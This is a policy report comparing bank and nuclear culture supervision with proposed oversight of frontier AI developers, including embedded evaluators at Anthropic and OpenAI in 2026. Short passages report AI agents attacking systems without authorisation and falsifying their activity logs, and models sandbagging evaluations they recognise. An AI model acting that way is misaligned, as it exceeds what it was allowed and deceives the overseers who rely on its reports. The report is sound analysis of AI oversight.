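### Timing the two methods

"Faster" might refer to the pace of the industry, the wait before an examination starts, the length of the examination, or the time a firm then takes to correct its problems. The bank method has a clear advantage only in the wait before an examination starts.

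A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, and a large bank's business usually changes over years, but a frontier AI developer may change its main product several times a year. In an extreme case, a developer might release four models in seven weeks. Some of them would probably be so closely related that an overseer might reasonably treat them as one generation, and the developer might not keep up that pace for long.

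DNB's *On-sites Pensioenfondsen en verzekeraars* (2022) gives a timetable for on-site examinations of insurers and pension funds, whatever the examination covers. A firm normally learns in December that it is on the following year's calendar, and it receives a letter asking for documents about eight weeks before the examination starts. A firm with an autumn slot can therefore wait most of a year for its examination, though DNB can examine a firm outside the calendar in exceptional cases.

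A supervisor in a hurry can move faster. APRA named its Commonwealth Bank panel 11 days after announcing the inquiry, and the investigation began in October, little more than a month later. But the power to start early is no use if a supervisor waits for a scandal, and APRA had reached its own diagnosis 20 months before it announced the inquiry.

An example in DNB's handbook shows that a behaviour and culture review can start on vague grounds. At one medium-sized firm, neither a fine nor a stronger position for risk managers had made much difference. The firm's regular supervisors asked for help because they couldn't "figure out or grasp" something about how people there behaved. The nuclear procedure doesn't let inspectors call in culture specialists on grounds this vague, though inspectors do follow up complaints that staff are afraid to raise safety concerns.

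A new AI overseer would also have to build a team and a method before it could examine anyone. In *DNB's bijdrage aan recente ontwikkelingen in het toezicht op gedrag & cultuur* (2018), Wijnand Nuijts, who headed DNB's culture department, writes that the work began with a policy document in April 2010 and that the first examinations followed in April 2011. According to Smeehuijzen and colleagues, two members of the team spent seven months of the preparation only reading research on organisations, leadership and decision-making. An AI overseer could reuse much of what they learned, but its staff would have to learn how AI companies work.

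DNB's timetable allows 12 weeks from the opening meeting to the final report, or 20 weeks from the earlier letter. An examination of culture at a large bank is unlikely to be quicker, since it includes 20 to 25 interviews. Reviewing several firms takes longer. DNB and the Irish central bank began a joint culture review of five Irish banks in November 2017, and their report was due about seven months later, in June 2018. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry covered only one bank and took eight months from announcement to publication.

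For nuclear plants, the closest figure comes from the routine assessment that McKenna's team proposed, which would put four or five people on site for a week. That excludes preparation and writing up. A full assessment at a troubled plant must take much longer, because assessors have to cover every trait at least twice. Still, these figures are no evidence that bank examinations are shorter.

Correcting a bank's culture can take years. Commonwealth Bank took three years and five months after the report to complete its remedial plan, and Wells Fargo spent more than seven years under its cap. DNB's *Op weg van reflex naar reflectie* (2023), the Dutch text of its review of 19 banks, notes that DNB stayed closely involved with some of them for several years in a row, and that stubborn habits change only with sustained attention. The two plants that relapsed after 2008 suggest that nuclear operators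 don't obviously do better.

The table below converts these periods into model releases at two assumed paces. The third column is based on the extreme case of four releases every seven weeks continuing throughout. The last column counts only major new models, at an assumed pace of one every six months per developer.

| Period | Length | Releases at four every seven weeks | Releases at one every six months |
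|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DNB examination, opening meeting to final report | 12 weeks | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| DNB examination, letter to final report | 20 weeks | 11 | fewer than 1 |
| Commonwealth Bank inquiry, announcement to report | 35 weeks | 20 | 1 |
| Commonwealth Bank's remedial plan, report to completion | 178 weeks | 102 | 7 |
| Commonwealth Bank's extra capital, first to last day | 230 weeks | 131 | 9 |

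The figure of 102 releases is not a forecast. But even at the slower pace, seven generations of models would pass while a developer carried out a programme as long as Commonwealth Bank's. An examination like DNB's would fit inside one generation. Correction is therefore the slow step, and faster examination would shorten the whole process only slightly. About 213 weeks passed between APRA's announcement and the completion of the plan. If the panel had worked twice as fast, it would have saved roughly 18 of those weeks, or 8%.

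Some of the examination time is nonetheless easy to save. DNB spends the first eight of its 20 weeks giving notice and collecting documents, the next six or seven on interviews and a draft report, and the last five or six on the firm's reply and the final version. An overseer with standing access to a company's records could skip most of the first stage. It should probably keep the last stage, because a firm that has had a chance to correct mistakes will find it harder to dismiss the report. DNB also discusses its first impressions with the firm before sending the draft, so leaders can start on an urgent problem within about six weeks of the opening meeting.

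AI developers would also wait less time than banks to be examined. By June 2018 DNB had carried out around 100 culture examinations in about seven years, or about 14 a year, with a specialist team of roughly ten people. At that rate, a team covering only five AI developers could examine each of them nearly three times a year. This is a generous estimate, since some of DNB's examinations were small and its regular supervisors already knew the firms. But it suggests that if culture supervision were too slow for AI, the cause would not be a lack of staff.

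### Can a finding outlast the product?

A defender of culture supervision can reply that culture changes more slowly than products, so counting releases is the wrong test. Leaders who tend to approve launches over a safety team's objections will probably do the same for the next model. An examiner who notices this habit in March has learned something useful about a release in September, even though nobody had built that model in March.

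The Commonwealth Bank case supports this reply. APRA's December 2015 criticism of the bank was still largely accurate in May 2018, even though the bank had changed its chair and its chief risk officer in between. A diagnosis stays useful because culture changes slowly, which also makes correction frustrating.

AI companies grow and reorganise much faster than an established bank. If a developer doubled its staff every year and nobody left, then by the end of a 20-week examination, 23% of its employees would have arrived since the first letter. By the end of a programme as long as Commonwealth Bank's, 91% would have arrived since the report. Newcomers do learn a company's habits from existing staff, as Schein's definition of culture implies, but they probably learn them less thoroughly when they outnumber those staff ten to one.

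How quickly a finding becomes outdated probably depends on whom it describes. The same few founders and executives may run a company while it doubles in size several times, so an examiner's assessment of how they treat bad news could stay accurate for years. A staff survey or an assessment of one research team might be out of date in months. DNB's focus on the boardroom, which its critics call too narrow, would be an advantage here, while a company-wide assessment like those done at nuclear plants would need repeating more often.

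DNB also counts substantial changes in a board or its senior management among the signs that may prompt an examination. An AI overseer could likewise return after a merger, a founder's departure or the break-up of a safety team, without waiting for its next scheduled visit. It would need to learn of such changes promptly, and a team that visits only occasionally may hear of them too late.

An examination would still be too slow for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. That decision may take only days, and it depends on tests of the model. An examination could help an overseer judge how far to trust the company's reports of its own test results.

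### Where nuclear practice is stronger

Nuclear inspectors can connect a concern about culture to an agreed measure of physical danger. The NRC counts an event as a possible precursor to an accident if it carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. McKenna uses that figure when discussing what counts as a significant decline in performance. Engineers can dispute the estimate, but they broadly agree on what they are estimating. AI has no equivalent measure, and borrowing a method from either industry won't supply one, so an examiner who found a careless team would struggle to say how much danger the carelessness had added.

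The NRC also keeps two resident inspectors at every operating plant, who see how a shift supervisor reacts to a fault when nobody has prepared for a visit. Smeehuijzen and colleagues describe DNB's culture team as examining a firm and then leaving, with the risk that any effect fades afterwards. They thought DNB would have to monitor culture continuously for the programme to stay credible. Other supervisors follow banks all year, but most of them are not trained to study behaviour.

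At an AI company, a resident inspector could learn of a reorganisation in the week it happened and call in the specialists, which would remove most of the wait before an examination. Residents are more exposed to capture than visitors, for the reasons given earlier. They would also need access to internal messages and test results more than a desk in the building. The NRC evidently values its own residents. According to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the changes it adopted in March 2026, together with related savings, cut routine inspection hours by 38% but left both residents in place.

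The third strength is that plant operators routinely log small problems and what they did about them, and inspectors read the logs. From 2007 to 2021, inspectors also assigned a cultural cause to about 80% of green findings each year. These records give an assessor hundreds of small, dated facts to check an impression against. Commonwealth Bank's overdue audit issues served a similar purpose, but an outsider had to collect them.

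The NRC is scaling back the American version of this. It expects to document fewer findings of very low significance, and inspectors' tags will be less specific. It has also decided to send its engineering inspection team every three years instead of every year. These changes may be sensible for an industry with decades of operating experience, but a young industry that copied the reduced version would give up the records before it had learned anything from them.

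The speed of AI development would also help an overseer find patterns in minor events. A well-run reactor produces few such events, so inspectors may need years to see a pattern. A developer that ships a model every few weeks, and tests many more internally, will miss deadlines, skip checks and overrule objections much more often. If it had to record these events, an overseer might see a pattern within months.

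## The argument for supervising AI developers like banks

Several writers have proposed that governments supervise frontier AI developers roughly as they supervise banks. They mostly argue for supervision in general, not for examining culture in particular, but a culture examiner would need most of the same powers. Their case is relevant to the fifth premise set out earlier, that AI developers resemble banks in the ways that matter, and to the sixth, that someone has the authority to act.

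### Why officials would need access and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a 2025 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Peter Wills argues for supervision on the grounds that officials know less than developers, detailed rules quickly go out of date, and many of the risks are still uncertain.

Officials largely rely on companies to tell them what has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Yet according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. LawAI thinks one reason may be uncertainty about which incidents must be reported. Supervisors who could read internal records could learn of incidents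 without waiting for a company's lawyers to decide whether to report them.

Access to records helps only if someone understands what they mean. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed that AI agents under evaluation were sending some unauthorised traffic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the engineers did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers had full access, and an official reading the same logs in May might well have missed the significance too.

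Bank regulators have signalled that generative AI and AI agents are developing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026). A supervisor can respond to such changes by asking a new question next week, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute.

The uncertainty of the risks is a harder problem for the argument. Wills accepts that many of the most serious ones are speculative, and thinks officials should therefore watch closely and hold off on rigid rules. A critic could answer that discretion over unmeasured risks is the "open-ended supervision" that the American court rejected in the Gulf Federal case. Wills's partial answer is that supervisors would at first mostly gather information and spread good safety practices among developers, and would use the heavier powers only if they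 found serious risks.

The law would prohibit companies from carrying out certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, observe internal meetings and find out about models that a company was using privately and had not yet announced. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

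Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a demanding test for using supervision. Other kinds of regulation must be unable to achieve the goal, the goal must outweigh the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision must be able to achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI passes. Anyone who takes catastrophic risks seriously will probably agree that the goal matters enough. It is harder to show that nothing else would work, because governments have barely tried the alternatives. The record of bank supervision also leaves real doubt about whether supervision would achieve the goal, since Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 supervisory findings still open.

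### A permanent team for each company

A more ambitious version of the proposal would give each developer its own team of supervisors, who would receive information continuously. The Federal Reserve similarly assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014.

One reason to supervise AI developers like banks is that companies can learn to satisfy predictable reporting requirements without becoming safer. It is much harder to prepare for an official who may ask about anything. Another reason is complexity. Outsiders need years of full-time attention to understand a large bank, and AI developers do not fully understand their own models. Continuous supervision also suits AI development because dangers can arise between product launches. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that developers often use their most capable models internally before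 releasing them, and that tools they never intend to sell largely escape existing regulation.

This kind of supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where failures could do great harm and there are few firms to watch. At the Federal Reserve's staffing levels, covering between five and ten American developers would take 75 to 200 people. A government could afford that and could charge the developers for it.

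*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that many more companies could compete at the frontier if progress stopped depending on enormous initial training runs. A supervisor could then keep permanent teams at the largest developers and examine the others less often, as bank supervisors do. But this works only for developers that keep control of their models. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside.

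The fact that banks and nuclear plants have permanent supervisors also doesn't show that such supervision was the best response to their failures. They may have it partly because those failures frightened voters.

### The company or the model

Wills's prohibition needs a threshold, and a threshold is itself a rule that can go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show how quickly this can happen. California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power when a user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took fewer operations to train than the bill's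 threshold.

Even the computing power used in training is difficult to measure. Regulators would have to decide whether to include computing power used to generate artificial training data or used on a run that failed and had to restart. They could try to define dangerous abilities directly, but if discovering such an ability brought a company under regulation, companies would have a reason not to look for one.

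Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the law to companies. For example, it could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Companies might try to stay under the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for common control, and an attempt would be fairly obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

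The argument also draws on a comparison between banks and drug companies. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous when its maker gets careless. A bank's product, however, can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail. Frontier AI is closer to banking, since a developer keeps changing its systems and has to keep defending them against new attacks. A developer can also create dangers that don't come from any particular model, for example by guarding a powerful algorithm badly, failing to vet new employees, or secretly removing an internal safeguard.

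That is a good argument for supervising the whole company, but it doesn't establish how much power supervisors should have. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree about that, and their framework could support anything from disclosure requirements to oversight as intensive as that of a nuclear plant. They also concede that a spending threshold would miss dangerous models from smaller firms if such abilities became cheap to develop.

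### When principles should become rules

Supervisors need some standard to apply. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, and having officials and independent third parties closely oversee how companies interpret them. Governments would meanwhile build expertise and write more specific rules as good practices emerged.

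How specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty and how far companies' incentives match the public interest. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can already specify what information developers must report about a model, but should only set goals for preventing misuse because the best techniques keep changing.

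The approach depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list so that readers can reject them. The most important one here is that officials are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If that is wrong, closely overseeing vague principles could be worse than setting crude rules, because it would give discretion to people who don't know how to use it. The assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public's is less helpful than it looks, because it counts against letting companies interpret vague principles for themselves but also suggests that they would exploit loopholes in precise rules.

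Nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. American regulators began with detailed rules and relied more on principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But unlike AI regulators, the early nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology first.

Most requirements on culture would probably have to remain principles. But a law can require the company to record serious safety objections and explain in writing why it overrode any of them, and an examiner can then check whether anyone uses the procedure.

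### The extra step to culture

Someone could accept all of these arguments and still hire only engineers and lawyers. Wills would let supervisors observe meetings, but that doesn't imply they should study how the participants treat one another.

The case for culture examiners needs some evidence that people's behaviour creates dangers that documents and model tests miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a secretly abolished safeguard isn't quite enough, because a lawyer with access to the files might discover it. A safeguard that still exists on paper but employees have learned not to use would be harder to discover. That resembles the situation at Commonwealth Bank, where the audit committee met regularly and the warnings were in writing.

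The lack of reliable tests for AI models strengthens the argument. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations that they recognised. When a test result is ambiguous, somebody has to decide whether to delay a release, and the decision may depend on whether people with doubts feel able to press them. When a company can measure less, its safety depends more on the judgment of a few people, so an overseer has more reason to find out how they exercise it. But the lack of reliable tests also makes it harder to tell whether the overseer's own judgment is right.

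If a supervisor can afford 20 people to oversee a company, each psychologist takes a place that an expert in model testing could fill. The evidence from banks does not show that the psychologist would do more good. It would be reasonable to try a few culture examiners within a larger team, but less reasonable to set up culture supervision on its own. DNB's specialists had colleagues who already knew the firms' finances, and an AI culture examiner would need colleagues who understood the models.

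### What AI developers lack

Bank supervisors also work with tools and institutions that took decades to develop. Few equivalents exist for overseeing AI developers, and some of the missing ones would be easier to create than others.

| What bank supervision relies on | Position at an AI developer | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measures of capital and liquidity | No agreed measure of how safe a model is | Test results, incident records and overdue safety work |
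| Extra capital as a penalty and a cushion | No equivalent of capital | Limits on training, releases or what AI agents may do |
| Deposit insurance | No comparable public guarantee | Government contracts or legal protection in return for accepting oversight |
| A licence to operate | No general licence to train frontier models | A ban on large training runs without supervision |
| Market prices that react to a bank's condition | No price that continuously tracks how dangerous a developer is | None |
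| A central bank that can lend in a crisis | Nobody who can reverse the spread of a dangerous system | None |

The missing safety measure is probably the biggest problem. As Mehta notes, a model's capability isn't an item on a balance sheet, so an auditor can't check whether the figures add up. A defender of bank-style supervision can answer that bank figures are also less reliable than they look. Banks made their assets appear less risky by choosing favourable assumptions, so international standard-setters agreed a minimum. Where it applies in full, a bank using its own models must count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. This makes imperfect AI measures more acceptable, but a supervisor still learns more from a disputed capital ratio than from none.

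The best reply to the objection about capital is that supervisors can put pressure on a company in other ways. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to have the power to stop a company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. A supervisor could make its response more proportionate by restricting one group of agents before halting all training. But APRA's A$1 billion capital add-on also gave Commonwealth Bank a bigger cushion against losses. Delaying a release gives people more time to find a fault, but it doesn't help cover the damage if they miss it.

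Deposit insurance gives the state a financial reason to supervise banks, because the insurer pays when they fail. Banks also get the insurance in return for accepting oversight. Supervision doesn't require a financial stake or an exchange of this kind, since governments supervise nuclear plants mainly to protect the public from harm. A state could offer AI developers protection from some lawsuits as an incentive to cooperate, but that would weaken one of their reasons to be careful.

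A licence is easier to provide because a legislature can create one, and Wills's prohibition would in effect do so. American proposals may not go so far. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the core of the FRONTIER bill is transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority and limits on state laws. An emergency power could matter a great deal in a crisis, but a supervisor also needs milder measures for ordinary times.

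Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers first publish who has the power to stop a system, then sign a contract with an independent body, and eventually be bound by law. Their precedent for the contract is the clearing house that New York's banks had long before the country had a central bank. It inspected members that were the subject of rumours and could suspend or expel any that failed. But expulsion hurt banks because they needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other. AI developers don't depend on a shared institution in that way, so an expelled company could carry on unless, say, its suppliers of chips or computing power also took part.

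### Secrets, salaries and automated work

Supervisors with access to a developer's systems would be attractive targets for spies. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Supervisors can reduce the risk by examining weights only on the company's premises. Culture examiners would rarely need the weights, because they work mainly from minutes, messages and interviews. These sources can still reveal valuable algorithms or security weaknesses, so examiners would need to protect their notes as carefully as the company protects its own.

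The government itself might misuse its access. Mehta worries that officials could use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities, demand secret access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. The last danger seems especially serious for culture supervision, because a hostile official could more easily fabricate a finding of bad culture than a finding that A$1 billion is missing. Mehta proposes legal limits on how the information is used, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them. These would help, but courts can review a finding properly only if the examiner has recorded the facts behind it.

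Governments would also struggle to hire people whom AI companies pay far more. Wills suggests attracting them with public service and authority over important decisions. That has worked for some central banks, though an AI researcher may be giving up much more money than a bank examiner does. Hiring should be easier for culture work, since organisational psychologists' other job options pay less. A psychologist can notice that an engineer has stopped objecting in meetings, but may need a technical colleague to judge whether the objections were important.

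A newer problem is that AI systems now do much of the work. An examiner could watch every executive meeting and still miss a decision that software agents made overnight, following instructions from someone who had since left. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, and only about one in five had a process for retiring agents. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough.

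People still choose the agents' goals and permissions, and decide whether anyone checks the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every agent have a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date. A supervisor would then know whom to interview. Examiners could also read agents' messages more easily than they can reconstruct an unrecorded conversation between people. But during the OpenAI incident, agents falsified their activity logs, so a supervisor would need records that the agents couldn't alter.

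Bank supervisors are already adapting to AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that an umbrella group has published for state examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. On 4 November the OCC, the national bank regulator, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating how banks use super intelligence in ordinary business. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) suggests that authorities may require human control over high-impact financial decisions and use AI in their own supervision.

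These steps show that supervisors can change what they examine, but they don't entirely answer the objection. A human approval means little if one person approves thousands of actions a day. As AI does more of the work, observing board meetings will probably reveal less about daily operations, though it may still reveal how leaders decided to hand over that work.

### Would supervision protect the largest companies?

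Supervision has fixed costs, which big companies can bear more easily than small ones. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank supervision expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that continuous supervision could strengthen large firms and make it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). The article also reports that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety concerns to promote regulation that would shield them from competition and liability.

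The best reply is to exempt small companies. Suppose a team of 20 supervisors cost $500,000 per person each year, including overheads, and the developer paid the whole $10 million. This fee would be 1% of the $1 billion research budget of a company at Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, and 0.05% of the budget of one spending $20 billion. The burden is uneven, but unlikely to keep out a company that can already spend $1 billion a year. The same fee would take a fifth of a start-up's $50 million budget.

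Besides paying fees, a company with one model could lose its main source of income if a supervisor delayed a release, while a larger rival could sell something else. Customers might also take supervision as a sign of approval and avoid exempt companies, even those with safer products. And because a supervisor can watch five companies more easily than fifty, officials might prefer a concentrated industry. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warns that trying to preserve bottlenecks in AI development could increase concentration and create opportunities for regulatory capture.

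A high threshold therefore answers much of the objection, but it leaves smaller developers unsupervised. If small companies could build equally dangerous systems, a government would have to either burden them with supervision or leave them unsupervised.

### Borrowing system-wide buffers instead

After 2008, bank regulators also worried about risks that build up across the whole financial system. Each bank may look sound on its own while all of them rely on the same assets or borrow from one another. Mehta proposes a similar system-wide approach for AI. A central body would collect reports from developers and tighten safeguards across the industry when capabilities advance quickly. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and focus on models that companies use internally.

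In place of capital, a company deploying a riskier model would have to do more testing, undergo more independent audits or accept tighter limits on what the model could reach. One of the main measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is 100, A is 0.8 and R is 0.5, the score is 40. Confining the same model to a small research team might reduce R to 0.05 and the score to 4. Mehta would set a minimum value of R for very capable models, so that companies couldn't treat them as harmless just because they were isolated.

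A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model fail, giving more weight to independent testers with better access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing would count as 1,000 hours if the testers could inspect the model's internals, but as 200 if they could only send it questions. A third measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, tracks how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

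This approach would catch different problems from those that examiners find inside a firm. If one method of bypassing safeguards worked on models from several companies, the central body could spot the pattern even if every company had an excellent board, but it could not tell that employees at one of those companies were afraid to report bad news. The horizontal reviews that Hsu described fall between the two approaches, because they compare firms but still rely on examiners' judgment.

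The formula is flawed for this purpose because total measured risk could fall just as capabilities surged. Mehta measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system the industry has built so far, which always scores 1. If that system's successor were twice as autonomous but used the same computing power and had the same relative reach, it would also score 1, while the scores of older, unchanged models would fall. Mehta would supplement the total with tests for dangerous capabilities and trends in performance benchmarks, which should catch some of these surges.

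Mehta acknowledges the objection that the figures are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. Developers would also supply much of the information and have an incentive to make their models look safer. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits as remedies. Those audits would still depend on what employees were willing to write down and tell the auditors, so there would be reason to look at a company's culture even with system-wide buffers in place.

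## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

Until September 2026, mostly academics and think tanks compared AI companies to banks. Then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the comparison in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for slowing AI development. He wanted every frontier AI company to give a team of outsiders ongoing access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. As a precedent, he mentioned that banks sometimes have regulatory "supervisors" working among their staff.

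Amodei was alarmed that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident became known by the name of one target, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thought the leading companies should slow down together, and saw embedded evaluators as the main way to verify that they had. These evaluators would have a narrower job than bank supervisors, because they would start from what a company has promised.

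Anthropic committed to the plan immediately and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy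 Accenture on more limited terms.

Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can make METR redact confidential information. METR may tell readers about the redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that some evidence about its safety work would help competitors or malicious users if published. Outsiders can read that evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion instead.

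METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first big test of the redaction terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October, so it started a month before Amodei's essay. It interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

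METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where they would most like to check it. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked for the full text, which a bank supervisor could have demanded. Anthropic declined because the redacted material could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could still share the text in confidence, and asked for a copy within a week.

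### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

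| Assessor | What it examines | How the work is organised |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
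| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |

Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and it must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's.

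Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. The pilot resembles bank supervision in that respect, since DNB also takes its confidential findings to the board.

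Apollo's terms are stricter about what employees tell its assessors. Apollo can't publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics compared the pilot with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read staff conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

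Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners and is glad it acted voluntarily. But he regards the pilot as a retreat from employee-level access, and notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships. The spokesperson also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

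A narrow scope can still allow thorough work. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, nearly four times what METR spent on its study of Anthropic's research speed. But the narrow scope keeps them from following an unexpected lead into another part of the company.

### Compared with a bank examiner

Amodei's precedent is accurate about where the outsiders sit. It is much less accurate about their powers.

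| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Banking law | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreements |
| **Who chooses them** | The supervisory agency | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| **Funding** | Public agency; the OCC charges banks compulsory fees | No payment, but free use of models | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
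| **Access** | Can demand non-public information | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, records and people |
| **Power to stop an activity** | Yes, within legal limits | None | None |
| **Publication** | Normally keeps findings confidential | Publishes after redactions | Publish after redactions; some results stay private |
| **Who can end the access** | Not the bank | Anthropic | Apollo's and Transluce's pilots expire |

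Bank supervision expert Julie Andersen Hill regards the evaluators' lack of power as a fundamental difference between them and bank examiners. Her comments to CNBC appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026). A bank examiner's agency can stop a line of business, limit growth or replace managers, whereas the evaluators can only investigate and report. If a company picks its evaluators, decides what they see and can ignore them, Hill thinks they look more like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

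Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for the big developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision before a release. That is somewhat useful, and it is roughly what bank supervisors achieve with private feedback. But embedded evaluators can't back their feedback with the threat of a sanction, as bank supervisors can.

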